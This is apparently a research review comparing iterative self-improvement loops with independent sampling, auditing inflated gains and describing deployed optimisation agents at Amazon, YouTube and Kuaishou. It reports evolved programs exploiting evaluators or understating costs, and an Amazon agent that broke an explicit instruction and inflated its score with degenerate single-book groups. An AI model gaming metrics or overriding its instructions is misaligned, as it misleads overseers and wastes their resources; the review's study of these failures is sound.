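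Much of this came from small programs that the agents wrote to inspect the screen. In one game, GPT-5.6 Terra misread the size of the symbols it needed to match. With a harness that let it change only its notes, it completed one of six levels in 1,415 actions. When it could also write tools, it wrote one to compare the symbols and finished the whole game in 256 actions.

On five games from the EdgeBench benchmark, with a 12-hour limit, harness changes raised the average score by 13% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 8.5% for GPT-5.4, or about 11% overall. However, GPT-5.4 did slightly worse on two of the five games.

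The gains in both benchmarks are relative to sequential refinement with a fixed harness, which is also a kind of iteration, so they don't show how well independent attempts would have done. Writing and running tools also didn't count towards the action limit in ARC-AGI-3, so the two methods may have used very different amounts of computation.

### Many short runs or a few long ones

Builders can also combine the two approaches by starting several independent loops and keeping the best result. In the experiments that exposed the transaction-scheduling exploit, Oved and colleagues looked for the best way to divide a budget between runs and iterations. They also ran OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve on four other tasks, again with 40 runs of 200 iterations each, and used the records to calculate what any smaller budget would have produced.

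The best split between the number of runs and their length varied. On PRISM, a task about scheduling work on language model servers, EvoX did best with 4 runs of 196 iterations and OpenEvolve with 36 runs of 22, given a budget of about 800 programs. But the split hardly mattered on this task, since EvoX averaged 26.254 with a single full run and reached only 26.256 with 40. On Cloudcast, a task about planning cheap data transfers, the best splits were similar for all three methods, at 5 to 7 runs of 114 to 162 iterations.

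The winner also depended on the number of runs. On Cloudcast, EvoX came last when each method had one run and first when each had forty. Only the best run counts, so a method with a low average can win with many runs if its results vary widely. In their later study of token costs, Oved and colleagues found that the top EvoX program on this task had understated its costs. Without that program, EvoX and AdaEvolve were about level. On the Heilbronn problem, a version of the triangle task used to test CoCoEvolve, AdaEvolve led with one run and EvoX led narrowly with forty. The later study found no exploits there, so that reversal is more trustworthy, though the score with forty runs still depends on a single best program.

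Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion on a larger scale in *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*. They compared 30 search designs on 12 combinations of model and problem, using more than 3.1 million model outputs. No design was reliably best, and versions of OpenEvolve generally did worse than simpler designs. Early progress predicted the final result, so the team also started several designs at once, stopped the weak ones and gave their budget to the rest. This worked better than choosing one design at random.

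The token study also compared the three methods with independent sampling. After removing exploits and giving both approaches the same number of tokens, Oved and colleagues found that evolution scored at most 5% higher on 12 of the 15 combinations of method and task. The other three were all on the Heilbronn problem, where evolution scored 23% to 28% higher.

They attribute much of evolution's usual advantage to how cost is counted, but their own figures only partly support this. Evolution scored 9% higher on average than independent sampling when both wrote the same number of programs, and 7% higher when both used the same number of tokens. The sixfold difference in cost mattered little because independent sampling gained little from the extra attempts. Removing the transaction-scheduling exploit had a far larger effect, because the exploit alone had made AdaEvolve look five times as good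 as independent sampling on that task.

A margin below 5% isn't always small. On circle packing, evolution with EvoX or AdaEvolve scored 4% higher than independent sampling, while AlphaEvolve's well-known result improved on the previous record by less than 0.1%. The margins also depended on the model. On Cloudcast, evolution scored about the same as independent sampling with GPT-5 mini, but 53% to 59% higher with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

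### When iteration wins

Iteration tends to outperform independent attempts when the loop gets informative feedback from outside the model, when those attempts leave room for improvement, and when a good solution has to be built in stages.

The Terminal-Bench results show the value of feedback most directly, because sequential refinement did worse than parallel sampling when there were no tests and better when there were. *Agentic Reverse Engineering* (2026) tested an agent that works out a hidden program from examples of its inputs and outputs. After 40 rounds of feedback, it passed 63.7% of tests on average, compared with 40.3% for the best of 40 independent attempts. The budgets were matched only by number of programs, so the agent probably used more tokens with feedback than the independent attempts did.

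*SimAuthor* (2026), which presents a system for writing scientific simulators, compared iteration with independent attempts at equal token use. On six tasks, 100 iterated attempts scored between 0.557 and 0.738, while the best of about 380 independent programs scored between 0.298 and 0.530.

Revising with feedback doesn't beat repeated sampling for every model. *CUDABeaver* (2026) gave seven models five calls each to repair faulty programs for graphics processors. Four did better by revising, and Qwen3.6-Plus gained the most, at 9.9 percentage points. Two did better with repeated sampling, including GPT-5.4, which scored 5.6 points lower when revising. The seventh showed almost no difference.

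Two problems in *LLM4LLM* (2026), which also concerns graphics processors, suggest why both approaches can be useful. On the first, ten independent attempts included an efficient program that combined all the steps, while ten rounds of revision ended with a cautious design that left the main calculation unchanged. On the second, the best independent attempt was slower than the standard code, but revision fixed a wrong output and then produced a faster program.

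A loop cannot beat independent attempts that already find the best available answer. This explains the two ties among all methods in the $20 comparison. It may also explain the contrast between Terminal-Bench and the games. Wang and colleagues suggest that the remaining Terminal-Bench failures may reflect the model's limits, which a better harness can't remove.

The case for building in stages comes from probability. Suppose a proof needs four intermediate results (lemmas), and the model has a 20% chance of proving each one. An independent attempt at the whole proof has a 1 in 625 chance of success. If a checker can confirm each lemma separately and the loop keeps those already proved, it needs about 20 attempts at single lemmas on average. *ProofEvolve* (2026) works roughly this way, using the proof checker Lean. With Claude Opus 4.8, it solved 71.2% of PutnamBench, a set of university competition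 problems, while 16 independent attempts per problem by the same model solved none. The comparison wasn't at equal cost, but a modest increase in sampling is unlikely to close a gap that large.

Even a very simple loop can benefit from building on its earlier outputs. In *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026) repeatedly asked a model to edit the best program found so far, without an archive or any reflection. They compared this with repeated edits to the original program, using the same number of model outputs. The prompt contained one program in both cases, so the two methods probably used similar amounts of compute. Editing the best program gave better results on circle packing and on Erdős' minimum-overlap problem, a question about how evenly two functions can overlap. Adding archives, rules for diversity or the output of each program did not improve these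 results.

The methods did not differ significantly on a third problem, which asks for a set of whole numbers with many distinct differences and few distinct sums. All of them reached about 95% of AlphaEvolve's score. The starting program searched only numbers below 250, whereas the best known sets include much larger ones. When Beck and colleagues removed that program, described the kind of set to look for and switched to another model, the score rose to 99%. As with the uncertainty inequality, the range of candidates the search could consider seems to have mattered more than the search method.

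### Harder problems and larger budgets

Defenders of elaborate loops can argue that $20 or five attempts is too little for iteration to show a benefit. The diminishing returns of independent sampling support this argument. In the example with an average score of 70, going from 1,000 to 10,000 attempts would raise the expected best score only from about 86 to 89. A loop would eventually overtake independent sampling if it kept improving at a steady rate instead of stalling.

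One of the nine mathematical problems, finding how many equal spheres can touch a central one in 11 dimensions, may illustrate this. Good answers usually extend known constructions. AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 spheres. With $20, ShinkaEvolve reached 402 and both simpler methods reached 438. All three fell far short of 593, so their ranking is weak evidence of which would do best with more money. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget, but it also had more expert knowledge, and either could explain its better result.

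Gideoni and colleagues expect their findings to hold at larger budgets. They cite a 2026 study by Tsoukalas and colleagues, in which a very simple proof-finding system was competitive with AlphaEvolve at hundreds of dollars per experiment. *OEIS Open* (2026) describes the elaborate agent from that study, which evolves a shared population of partial proofs and can use a specialised prover to fill the gaps. The simple system was also a form of code evolution, so this result again supports simple loops over complicated ones but does not test independent sampling.

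A direct test would extend both curves until they cross or clearly separate. The token study stopped at 28 to 48 million tokens because it ran out of independent attempts. At that point, doubling the attempts improved the best score by 0% to 3.6%, depending on the task, while evolution was still improving. The reported margins are therefore probably too low for larger budgets. The recorded evolution runs continue well beyond this point, so the test mainly needs more independent attempts.

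*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) compares 25,600 independent attempts with the same number from OpenEvolve, which is roughly the right size for this comparison. The paper's method also trains the model during the search, so a win for that method would not show whether loops with fixed weights beat independent attempts. OpenEvolve was also at a disadvantage, because its prompts grew so long that the context limit cut off many of its answers.

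*FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) is a harder test. It gave AI systems $300 for each of 68 unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős and required a computer-checked proof. The success rate was about 3%, so the expected cost of a solution was roughly $10,000. Further attempts and higher spending brought the total to five solved problems. Two of these were solved in only one of three attempts, which favours repeated attempts, and four of the solutions cost more than $300, which favours longer runs. The paper proposes measuring how the number of solutions grows with the budget per attempt and with the number of attempts.

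## Audits of how much reported improvement is real

A comparison at equal cost shows whether a loop was worth running, but it assumes the scores are accurate. A loop that tries many candidates on a small selection set and keeps the highest scorer tends to keep one that scored well partly by luck. That luck doesn't carry over to new examples, so the winning score is too high. Statisticians call this the *winner's curse*.

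Reporting the best of several scores can exaggerate improvement even when nobody cheats and the evaluator has no flaw. Suppose four instructions would each answer 70% of a very large set of questions correctly. On 16 questions, each will score a little above or below 70% by chance, and the best of four independent scores averages about 81%. Reporting the best score therefore exaggerates performance by about 11 points on average. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a statistical analysis of randomised experiments, separates this exaggeration from *regret*, the loss from choosing an option other than the best one. In this example the regret is zero, because the four instructions are equally good.

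### How large the exaggeration should be

In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang derive the expected exaggeration for a single round. A proposer writes K candidates, and the loop scores them and the incumbent on the same n items. Candidate k has a true effect Δₖ, the change in accuracy it would bring on new items. The true effects in a round follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s. The measured gain of candidate k is

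Δₖ + c + ηₖ.

The term c is an error that all candidates share, because the loop compares them with the same incumbent. If the incumbent happens to do badly on these items, every candidate looks better. The term ηₖ is the candidate's own error. Its variance is v/n, where v, the candidate's noise variance per item, is half the variance of the difference between two candidates' results on an item.

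The shared error moves all the candidates together, so it has no influence on which one wins. The winner depends on how the measured gains spread around their average, and the standard deviation of that spread is

σ = √(s² + v/n).

The best of K draws from a normal distribution lies on average κ standard deviations above the mean, where κ is about 1.03 for four draws and 1.77 for sixteen. The winner therefore appears to beat the average candidate by κσ. Real differences between candidates make up only a fraction of the variance,

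h = s²/σ²,

and on average the same fraction of the winner's lead is real. On a fresh selection set the shared error averages zero, so the expected overstatement is

(1 − h)κσ.

In this example, four candidates have true effects with a standard deviation of 3 points, and each has its own noise variance of 0.05 per item. With 16 items, the standard deviation of each candidate's own error is 5.6 points, which gives σ = 6.3 points and h = 0.22. The winner appears 6.5 points better than the average candidate but is really about 1.5 points better. With 256 items, the error falls to 1.4 points and h rises to 0.82, so the winner appears 3.4 points better and is really 2.8 points better. Writing more candidates per round increases the winner's real lead, but increases the exaggeration by more points. With 16 candidates and 16 items, the winner would appear 11.2 points better than average and really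 be 2.5 points better.

A candidate can beat the average candidate and still be worse than the incumbent. If the average candidate in this example is 5 points worse than the incumbent, the winner with 16 items will, on average, look 1.5 points better than the incumbent but be 3.5 points worse. Greedy acceptance also keeps a winner only when its measured gain is positive, so chance inflates the scores of accepted changes more than those of winners in general. The formula therefore understates how much their gains are exaggerated on average.

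### What the loops reported and what they gained

Hu and Tang tested the model on loops in which small open Qwen models rewrote their own instructions, producing four rewrites a round. The tasks were sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77), and GSM8K. In one set of runs, they also scored every rewrite on 600 held-out items to see which ones helped. On TREC, most first-round rewrites improved on the one-sentence starting instruction. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of rewrites beat the current instruction, depending on the model and the task, and the average rewrite lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 13.5 points. Using a larger model to propose the rewrites made little difference.

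With 16 selection items, between 1% and 51% of the winner's apparent lead over the average candidate was real. Hu and Tang's statistical model predicted this fraction, h, with an average error of 0.064 across nine settings, though they had calculated h from the same data. In a harder test, they ran loops on small selection sets, having estimated the distribution of true effects beforehand from separate runs. Gains from changes accepted in the first round were overstated by an average of 9.1 points with 16 items, 3.2 with 64 and 0.1 with 256, compared with predictions of 9.0, 3.8 and 1.3. The close match at 16 items is partly due to errors that cancel out. On TREC with the smaller language model, the predicted overstatement was 5.9 points and the observed overstatement was 1.9, while on Banking77 the figures were 7.0 and 12.9.

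Hu and Tang then wrote down their hypotheses and tests before running a larger study of four combinations of model and task, with eight runs of each set-up and 20 rounds per run. By the end of the greedy runs, loops with only 16 selection items scored 13 to 20 points higher on those items than on held-out ones. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. On TREC, the larger set also led to better instructions, and the smaller model's held-out gain rose from 13.7 to 24.2 points. On GSM8K, it made no clear difference. The two set sizes were not compared at equal budgets, since the larger set requires scoring 16 times as many items.

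Selection-set gains also overstate held-out gains for newer models and established optimisers. The table covers a loop in which Qwen3.5-4B started from an already competent instruction; the prompt optimiser GEPA; and MIPROv2, which writes a pool of instructions and then searches it by Bayesian optimisation. Each pair of figures gives the gain on the selection set, then the held-out gain, in percentage points.

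| Method | Task | 16 selection items | 256 selection items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop, competent start | TREC | 14.8, −1.5 | 6.0, 4.6 |
| Loop, competent start | Banking77 | 11.7, 0.2 | 3.6, 2.0 |
| GEPA | TREC | 45.0, 18.5 | 17.0, 19.0 |
| GEPA | Banking77 | 22.5, 3.7 | 4.5, 0.8 |
| MIPROv2 | TREC | 11.2, 5.8 | 12.1, 11.4 |
| MIPROv2 | Banking77 | 5.0, −1.6 | 2.5, 0.1 |

When the loop had a competent starting point and 16 items, almost all of its apparent gain was luck. GEPA did improve results on TREC, but by less than half as much as its selection scores implied. The published GEPA results come from separate test sets, so this exaggeration doesn't affect them.

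GEPA's held-out gain did not grow with the size of the selection set. With either set, GEPA had a budget of 2,250 scored examples, which allowed a pool of 91 programs with the small set but only 9 with the large one. A small selection set can therefore be sensible for search even if it measures the result poorly. MIPROv2 chose from almost the same pool of instructions in both cases, and on TREC the larger set roughly doubled its held-out gain.

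### Drift and lock-in

Over many rounds, the damage depends on whether the loop draws new selection items each time. Suppose every proposal lowers accuracy by 2 points, so that no choice among them can help, and each round uses fresh items. The loop accepts the luckiest of four candidates whenever its measurement error exceeds 2 points. With v = 0.05 as before, and ignoring the shared error, that happens in 83% of rounds with 16 items and 27% with 256. If each change does harm d and the loop accepts one with probability p, the expected loss per round is

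d × p,

or about 1.7 points with 16 items and 0.5 with 256. Every accepted change has a positive measured gain, so the log shows steady progress while the program gets worse.

Most loops reuse the same items, which can halt this decline. For example, an incumbent with a true accuracy of 60% might have won its place by scoring 72% on the selection set. A later candidate with a true accuracy of 65% that also scores 65% on those items will lose to it. The incumbent's lucky score makes it harder for both harmful and useful candidates to replace it, a possible effect that Hu and Tang call *lock-in*. The effect is weaker if later candidates share the same luck, as rewrites of one instruction partly do.

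Their runs are consistent with this account but don't prove it. When the incumbent had itself won on the same 16 items, the measured gains of accepted changes were too high by 5.2 points on average, while the model for fresh items predicts 9.7. In the exploratory runs, the share of candidates with a positive measured gain fell from 61% in the first round to 1.7% in rounds 11 to 20. The share with a positive held-out gain fell only to 16%, so the loop seems to have rejected some improvements. But most of these improved accuracy by less than 1.8 points, which is too small to distinguish from no change with 600 items, so lock-in may have reduced accuracy only slightly.

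Drawing fresh items every round did not help in the one setting where Hu and Tang tried it, TREC with 64 items. Over three runs, the loop with fresh items accepted 33 changes and gained 14.4 points on average, while the loop that reused its items accepted 16 and gained 21.3.

The steady decline that the fresh-item model allows also failed to replicate when items were reused. In three exploratory runs on Banking77 with 16 items, held-out accuracy fell by an average of 5.4 points. In the eight pre-registered runs, it fell by 0.6 points, with a standard error of 0.7, and only four runs showed any decline. Selection scores in those eight runs still rose by 12.5 points.

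### Whether stricter acceptance helps

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) proposes a test based on betting that demands stronger evidence for each change, to reduce the risk of accepting bad changes by luck. The candidate and the incumbent answer the same questions, and the test counts only those that exactly one of them gets right. It starts with a stake of 1 and bets half the current stake on the candidate for each counted question. The stake therefore grows by half if the candidate was right and shrinks by half if the incumbent was. The loop accepts the candidate once the stake reaches 20.

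If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, the bets are at best fair, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the test runs. Acceptance takes at least eight wins in a row, because seven wins multiply the stake by only about 17 (1.5⁷) and eight by about 25.6 (1.5⁸).

The guarantee covers one candidate at a time, so a loop that tests 100 useless candidates could still accept as many as five of them on average. Hu and Tang point out that the guarantee also no longer holds if the loop picks the best-scoring of several candidates before the test or reuses items from earlier rounds.

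ZayxShawn tried the test on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, using 40 selection items and 120 fresh items to check each decision. In one experiment, the starting prompt contained a harmful instruction that the proposer could remove for a very large gain. Under greedy acceptance, 30% to 42% of the accepted changes brought no improvement on the fresh items. PACE accepted only the one real improvement. In another experiment, the models' answers varied at random and no large improvement was available. Greedy acceptance accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, 72% to 100% of them false, and the smallest model's accuracy fell by 4.9 points. PACE accepted almost nothing. A simpler paired test on a fixed number of questions did about as well in both experiments, so the results support the general use of testing more than the betting method.

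Hu and Tang's pre-registered runs point the other way. They tried three stricter rules with 16 selection items:

- **A paired significance test** (McNemar's test) accepted only three changes in 16 runs on TREC. The final gains were 7.4 and 12.3 points smaller than with greedy acceptance for the two models.
- **Select-then-confirm** chooses a candidate on half the items and requires it to win on the other half. It finished 1.6 points behind greedy acceptance on average, a difference that could be chance.
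- **A Bayesian rule** uses separate runs to estimate how often proposals help and by how much. It finished 2.1 points behind (p = 0.06).

The same rules did improve isolated decisions on fresh items. With 16 items, the average greedy decision lowered accuracy by 0.47 points. The Bayesian rule did 0.77 points better, mainly because it accepted a change in 8% of decisions instead of 44%, but more than half of the changes it accepted were still harmful.

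The conflict with PACE arises partly because the available gains differed in size. ZayxShawn's planted gain was worth 57 to 74 points, which a strict test can confirm with a handful of questions. On TREC, the Qwen2.5 loops improved in several smaller steps, most of them too small to confirm with 16 items. When ZayxShawn planted a gain of only about 18 points, PACE captured 14 of them, while greedy acceptance captured all 18 but also accepted some harmful changes. A strict rule suits a loop with little left to gain, but it misses real gains in a loop that still has many modest improvements to make.

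The decline of ZayxShawn's weakest agent is harder to reconcile with the runs on Banking77. It rests on three runs, so it may be due to chance, but it may also be drift. The agent's answers to the same question varied, so an incumbent's lucky score probably didn't carry over from one round to the next. Hu and Tang scored each instruction once per run and stored the result, so a lucky score could persist and cause lock-in. Neither study tested this explanation.

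### Gains that depend on the test

Some agents have no acceptance rule and add lessons to a memory as they work. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) re-tested two such methods for web browsing, using GPT-5 mini and running each experiment three times. On the WebArena benchmark, with the tasks in their standard order, the better method raised the success rate by 1.5 points (p = 0.23). With the tasks shuffled, the same method lowered it by 4.5 points. The standard order begins with easier tasks, so the agent collects its first lessons from tasks at which it mostly succeeds.

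This is a real decline, measured against an agent with no memory, so it doesn't contradict the failed replication on Banking77. Bad lessons cause it, even without lucky scores. The agents stored advice to call a website's programming interface, which their browser could not do. When a map page failed to load, one agent estimated the distance with a formula for points on a sphere. The estimate was occasionally right by chance, and the trick spread to later tasks through the memory. Giving the model more information about the tasks and the environment when it wrote its lessons recovered 31% of the loss.

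Memory also made results less predictable. The spread between runs grew in 17 of 24 comparisons. With one method, the gap between the best and worst of three runs on tasks involving the code-hosting site GitLab widened from 4.4 to 7.8 points. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread, but they show that a single run can't establish a gain of a point or two.

Even a system that hasn't changed can seem to improve. *Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) audited methods that train a model's weights. The loops discussed here leave the weights fixed, but the measurement problem is the same. Xu and colleagues gave an untrained model the same 200 mathematics problems twice, with random sampling switched off. It appeared to learn six problems and forget nine, largely because the server processed the requests in different batches. Another common measure counts the problems that a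 model failed in all 128 attempts and later solved at least once. On this measure, the unchanged model "gained" 7 of 25 problems. Xu and colleagues therefore recommend measuring how much an unchanged system appears to change, and doing so repeatedly, because four repeats were too few for a stable estimate. In Hu and Tang's study, the same starting instruction scored anywhere from 61.0% to 64.3% on the same 600 GSM8K problems.

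Repeating runs doesn't average out the errors that faulty benchmarks cause. *The Limits of Prompt-Based Self-Improvement in Language Model Agents* describes an audit of 74 tasks that agents often failed. All 74 had problems in the benchmark, and only 35 also showed a fault in the agent. Because the audit picked tasks with many failures, it doesn't measure how common such defects are. Still, an agent that reflects on one of these failures may learn to correct a fault it doesn't have. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Guardrails*, describe harness edits for failures that never happened. An acceptance rule that checks only whether the failure has disappeared will accept these edits.

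Published work often lacks the checks that would expose these problems. Arce (2026) audited the methods of 41 papers and, according to Hu and Tang, found that they commonly omitted validity controls. According to the audit's title, most papers on self-improving agents fail two or more "evaluation traps".

Other gains survive on new tasks. *Agent Plasticity* (2026) measures how efficiently agents use experience to improve on held-out tasks. The agents get a fresh context but keep the notes and tools they have made. Some frontier agents made large, lasting gains, while others stayed near their starting level. The gains often carried over only partly to tasks that differed more from the practice tasks.

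### Correcting the reported gain

*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes SIREN, a method that corrects the final figure without changing the search. It treats the search's shortlist of candidates as fixed and needs a pool of items that the search has not used. It repeatedly splits this pool in two, weights the candidates by their scores on one half, and measures the weighted result on the other, so that no item is used both to choose and to grade a candidate in the same split.

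In tests with eleven open models on mathematics and law questions, the winner's score on the full pool averaged 1.0 to 3.1 points above the reference value, depending on the subject and the search method. Much of that gap arises because the reference is close to a plain average of the whole shortlist, which a good winner should beat even if its score isn't exaggerated. A candidate that scores 35% gets only 1.1 times the weight of one that scores 25%. A fairer comparison is with another rule in the same experiment, which repeatedly picks the best candidate on one half of the pool and grades it on the other. The winner's score exceeded that result by only 0.7 to 0.9 points.

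This is far less than in Hu and Tang's loops, probably because the search did not use the pool, so only the final choice could overfit to it. Even so, a difference of one point can reverse the result of a close comparison. In one comparison on mathematics, tuning seemed to raise GLM-4's score from 25.5% to 25.7%, but the chosen prompts averaged 24.8% on the halves that were not used to select them.

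Hu and Tang tested a simpler remedy. The builder sets aside 64 items that the loop never uses for selection, and scores only the starting instruction and the incumbent on them. This takes 128 evaluations, a tenth of what a 20-round loop with 16 selection items uses to score candidates. In 151 such runs, the gain measured on the selection set was 10.8 points too high on average. The gain measured on the 64 separate items had an average error of zero.

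A single audit is still imprecise. Its root-mean-square error was 5.7 points, compared with 15.5 for the loop's own figure, but the average real gain in these runs was only 6.2 points. Shrinking each accepted gain by an estimate of h, using only the loop's own records, removed most of the bias but left a root-mean-square error of 10.7 points. Doubling the audit to 128 items cut its error to 4.4 points, and detecting a gain of a few points would take a few hundred items. The audit items also have to stay out of the search, because using their scores to decide which program to keep turns them into a second selection set.

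## Long runs and deployed systems

Companies that run optimisation loops on live products can run A/B tests, which most benchmark studies can't, by giving the new version to some users and the old version to the rest. An A/B test shows whether a change helped, but not whether the loop was a good way to find it. Testing that would require comparing the loop with engineers or with independent attempts by the same model, on the same problem and with the same budget. Of the companies below, only YouTube came close to such a comparison, and only on stored data. The reports also come from the teams that built the systems, and a team whose loop achieved nothing has little reason to publish.

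### Twelve weeks at Amazon

*AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a twelve-week project in which Amazon's book recommendation team ran more than 220 experiments on two systems, using loops modelled on Karpathy's autoresearch. The matching system represents each book as a list of 128 numbers, with similar lists for books bought by the same customers. Its agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, rewrote the whole training script for each experiment, and each experiment took 9 to 19 hours on several GPUs. The sorting system arranges books in a hierarchy of groups. Its agent changed only the settings and the architecture, and each experiment took 6 to 52 minutes and cost about 1/760 as much as one on the matching system.

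The matching system's score is how often a customer's next purchase is among the six books nearest to one they had already bought. Engineers had reached 3.79% after four weeks of work. The loop averaged 6.18% across 11 evaluation dates, 1.63 times the engineers' figure. Its best result was 6.90%, or 1.82 times their figure.

For the sorting system, the score is

0.5 × L1 + 0.3 × L2 + 0.2 × L3,

where L1, L2 and L3 are the average similarities between books in the same group at the first three levels of the hierarchy. It rose from 0.348, after two or three days of manual work, to 0.735. Both scores come from stored data, and live tests had only just begun.

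Much of the effort was wasted. On the matching system, 18% of experiments failed for technical reasons such as running out of memory. One bug sent 70 million pieces of text to a single GPU, which processed them for more than ten hours while the other GPUs sat idle. In one run of the sorting system, 11 experiments in a row failed because the evaluator could not finish within its ten-minute limit, and the agent kept going until a person intervened.

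The agents also repeated experiments that had already failed. The sorting agent tried training for 100 epochs (passes over the data) at least six times across several runs, even though its instructions said that 100 epochs caused overfitting and told it not to test this again. Each attempt failed because the model overfitted. The agent justified such repeats by arguing that the circumstances had changed. On the matching system, about five experiments repeated configurations already recorded as failures. The sorting agent ignored a correct lesson, which is a different problem from the harm that a false lesson can do in experiments on agent memory. Chandran and colleagues partly blame limited context and the lack of a lasting memory, but neither explains why an agent would break a rule in its current instructions.

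Other failures concerned judgement. One run spent five experiments on variations that changed the score by no more than 0.008. The matching agent proposed a network without mentioning that it needed far more GPU memory than the baseline. The sorting agent raised its score by creating more and smaller groups, until many of the deeper ones contained a single book. The team restricted this and added other measures of usefulness, but in 15 runs no version met all three targets at once. Chandran and colleagues conclude that the targets inherently conflict, which may be true, but 150 failed attempts by one kind of agent aren't enough to establish it.

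### What the added checks contributed

The team added two more agents to the matching system, both running on Claude Opus 4.6. The Code Fixer rewrites each script before it runs. On its first use it corrected 14 bugs, including one that would have run an eight-GPU job on one GPU. It replaced a reviewer that had only described problems and had once returned unreadable output 14 times in a row. The Criticizer suggests a different direction in a few sentences, but only when the best score has improved by less than 8% over five experiments. The team also moved the record of findings to permanent storage so that each new job could read the findings from earlier ones.

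The sorting system had lighter safeguards. The loop restored the previous version when an experiment failed, and a person revised the instructions between runs. Chandran and colleagues suggest checking experiments beforehand when they use a lot of resources and undoing them afterwards when they use few. This is sensible advice, though two systems are weak evidence for it.

The best scores on the matching system rose as the team added agents.

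| Stage | Best score |
|---|---|
| Engineers only | 3.79% |
| One agent changing settings and architecture | 3.73% |
| One agent rewriting code | 4.17% |
| With the Code Fixer | 5.48% |
| With the Code Fixer and the Criticizer | 6.90% |

These stages came one after another, so each could build on what the earlier ones had found. Chandran and colleagues acknowledge that more experiments alone might explain some of the rise. Their best evidence for the Criticizer comes from one piece of advice, that the problem lay in the input data, not the model. Over the next three experiments the score rose from 5.48% to 5.98%, about a third of the gain in the final stage.

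People changed the direction of the search on the sorting system three times. Before the first change, the agent had already raised the score from 0.348 to 0.691, nearly 90% of the total gain. Some of that early gain may not be a real improvement, because one of the agent's first discoveries was to allow more groups, which the team later had to restrict.

The matching agent made one useful change that the score did not measure. Purchase records covered only about 17% of the books, and the engineers' system left out the rest. During an unrelated experiment, the agent identified this gap and added a way to place a book using only its text, which made coverage 5.8 times as large. Nobody had asked for this, but the agent's instructions included coverage statistics.

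Chandran and colleagues estimate that the loops saved about eight engineer-weeks. They added up the engineering equivalent of the matching system's failed experiments, the repeated tests on both systems, and the manual work that 220 experiments would normally require. The first two are the agents' own wasted work, so it is strange to count them as savings. The failed experiments amount to about 11 runs, or 100 to 200 hours of machine time, not engineers' time. The third item assumes that engineers would have needed as many experiments, although about 35% of the sorting system's experiments were unproductive. The published method also doesn't subtract the time people spent building the checks, revising instructions and inspecting results. No team of engineers did the same work for comparison, so the true saving could be much larger or smaller.

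### Live tests at YouTube

*Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports the best-measured results from a live product. At YouTube, one agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro proposes changes to the model that ranks videos and scores each change on stored data. A second agent chooses which changes to test on real users. Both agents read a journal of past trials.

The report gives live results for seven changes on one part of the site. Four clearly raised the main YouTube-wide metric, and six clearly raised a narrower metric for that part of the site. Switching to a different training algorithm, for example, raised the YouTube-wide metric by 0.06% (95% confidence interval 0.03% to 0.09%). Two of the changes mainly saved computation, and together they made training eight times as fast.

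On average, the agents' changes did better than 64% of the launches that engineers had produced by hand over six months on the YouTube-wide metric, and better than 73% on the narrower one. This comparison covers only changes good enough to launch and doesn't account for the number of attempts behind them. The agents ran around 100 experiments a week, while engineers ran about one to ten.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the journal helped. They gave the agent different amounts of history on the task of choosing a training algorithm and its settings, let it try 70 ideas, and ran each version six times. The table shows the loss on a standardised scale, where lower is better.

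| History in the prompt | Loss | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| All trials, best first | −0.84 | −1.70 to −0.01 |
| Five best trials | −0.72 | −1.49 to 0.05 |
| All trials, by date | 0.06 | −0.93 to 1.05 |
| Best trial only | 0.11 | −0.76 to 0.98 |
| None | 1.05 | 0.94 to 1.16 |

An agent with no history is in effect making 70 independent attempts, so this is strong evidence that past results improved the search. Giving the agent only the best trial closed half the gap between no history and the full sorted record, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from having a good solution to build on. The intervals are too wide to support Wang and colleagues' conclusion that the agent needs the full record in sorted order. The versions also had equal numbers of ideas but not of tokens.

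The benefit depended on the model. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, given the full sorted history, scored 0.85, only slightly better than Gemini 2.5 Pro with no history. When the agent was not told to balance safe and adventurous ideas, it tended to make tiny changes, such as raising a learning rate from 0.1 to 0.11.

### From 374 ideas to ten launches

*AgentX* (2026) describes a larger operation at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company. Over three weeks, three copies of the system proposed 374 ideas for the main video feed and local services. Of these, 106 passed review, 100 reached live tests and 10 did well enough to launch.

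The AgentX team classified the reasons for rejecting the other 268.

| Reason for rejection | Share |
|---|---|
| Another experiment was already using the parameter | 64.7% |
| The necessary data on users or videos was unavailable | 14.5% |
| The idea broke a fixed rule or went outside the permitted scope | 7.5% |
| A feature that the idea relied on was switched off | 6.4% |
| The idea overlapped with a past or current experiment | 5.2% |
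| The hypothesis was weak or put protected metrics at risk | 1.2% |
| The idea was impossible to implement | 0.6% |

The team attributes 91.4% of the rejections to the company's platform and 8.7% to the agent, and concludes that a tool for spotting conflicts would help more than a smarter agent. The classification is biased towards this conclusion because it counts each idea only under the first reason that applies, starting with parameter conflicts and leaving weak hypotheses until near the end. An idea that was both weak and blocked therefore counts as blocked. Better ideas would also help, since 90 of the 100 ideas that reached users failed to qualify for launch.

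The launches on the main feed raised the time people spent in the app by a combined 0.561%. Each copy of AgentX produced 1.1 launches and a gain of 0.0623% per week, compared with 0.08 launches and 0.0167% for an engineer working by hand. AgentX gained more because it launched more changes, although an engineer's ideas were nearly twice as likely to reach launch and, on these figures, each of an engineer's launches was worth nearly four times as much. The comparison isn't a controlled experiment, since the engineers didn't work on the same ideas under the same conditions. Picking the 10 best results from 100 tests probably also exaggerates the total, through the winner's curse.

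The team credits the system's growing experience for a rise from 15 to 60 simultaneous experiments over the three weeks. Weekly launches grew more slowly, from two to five. A new system also tends to speed up as its operators remove early faults, and there was no copy without the accumulated experience to compare it with.

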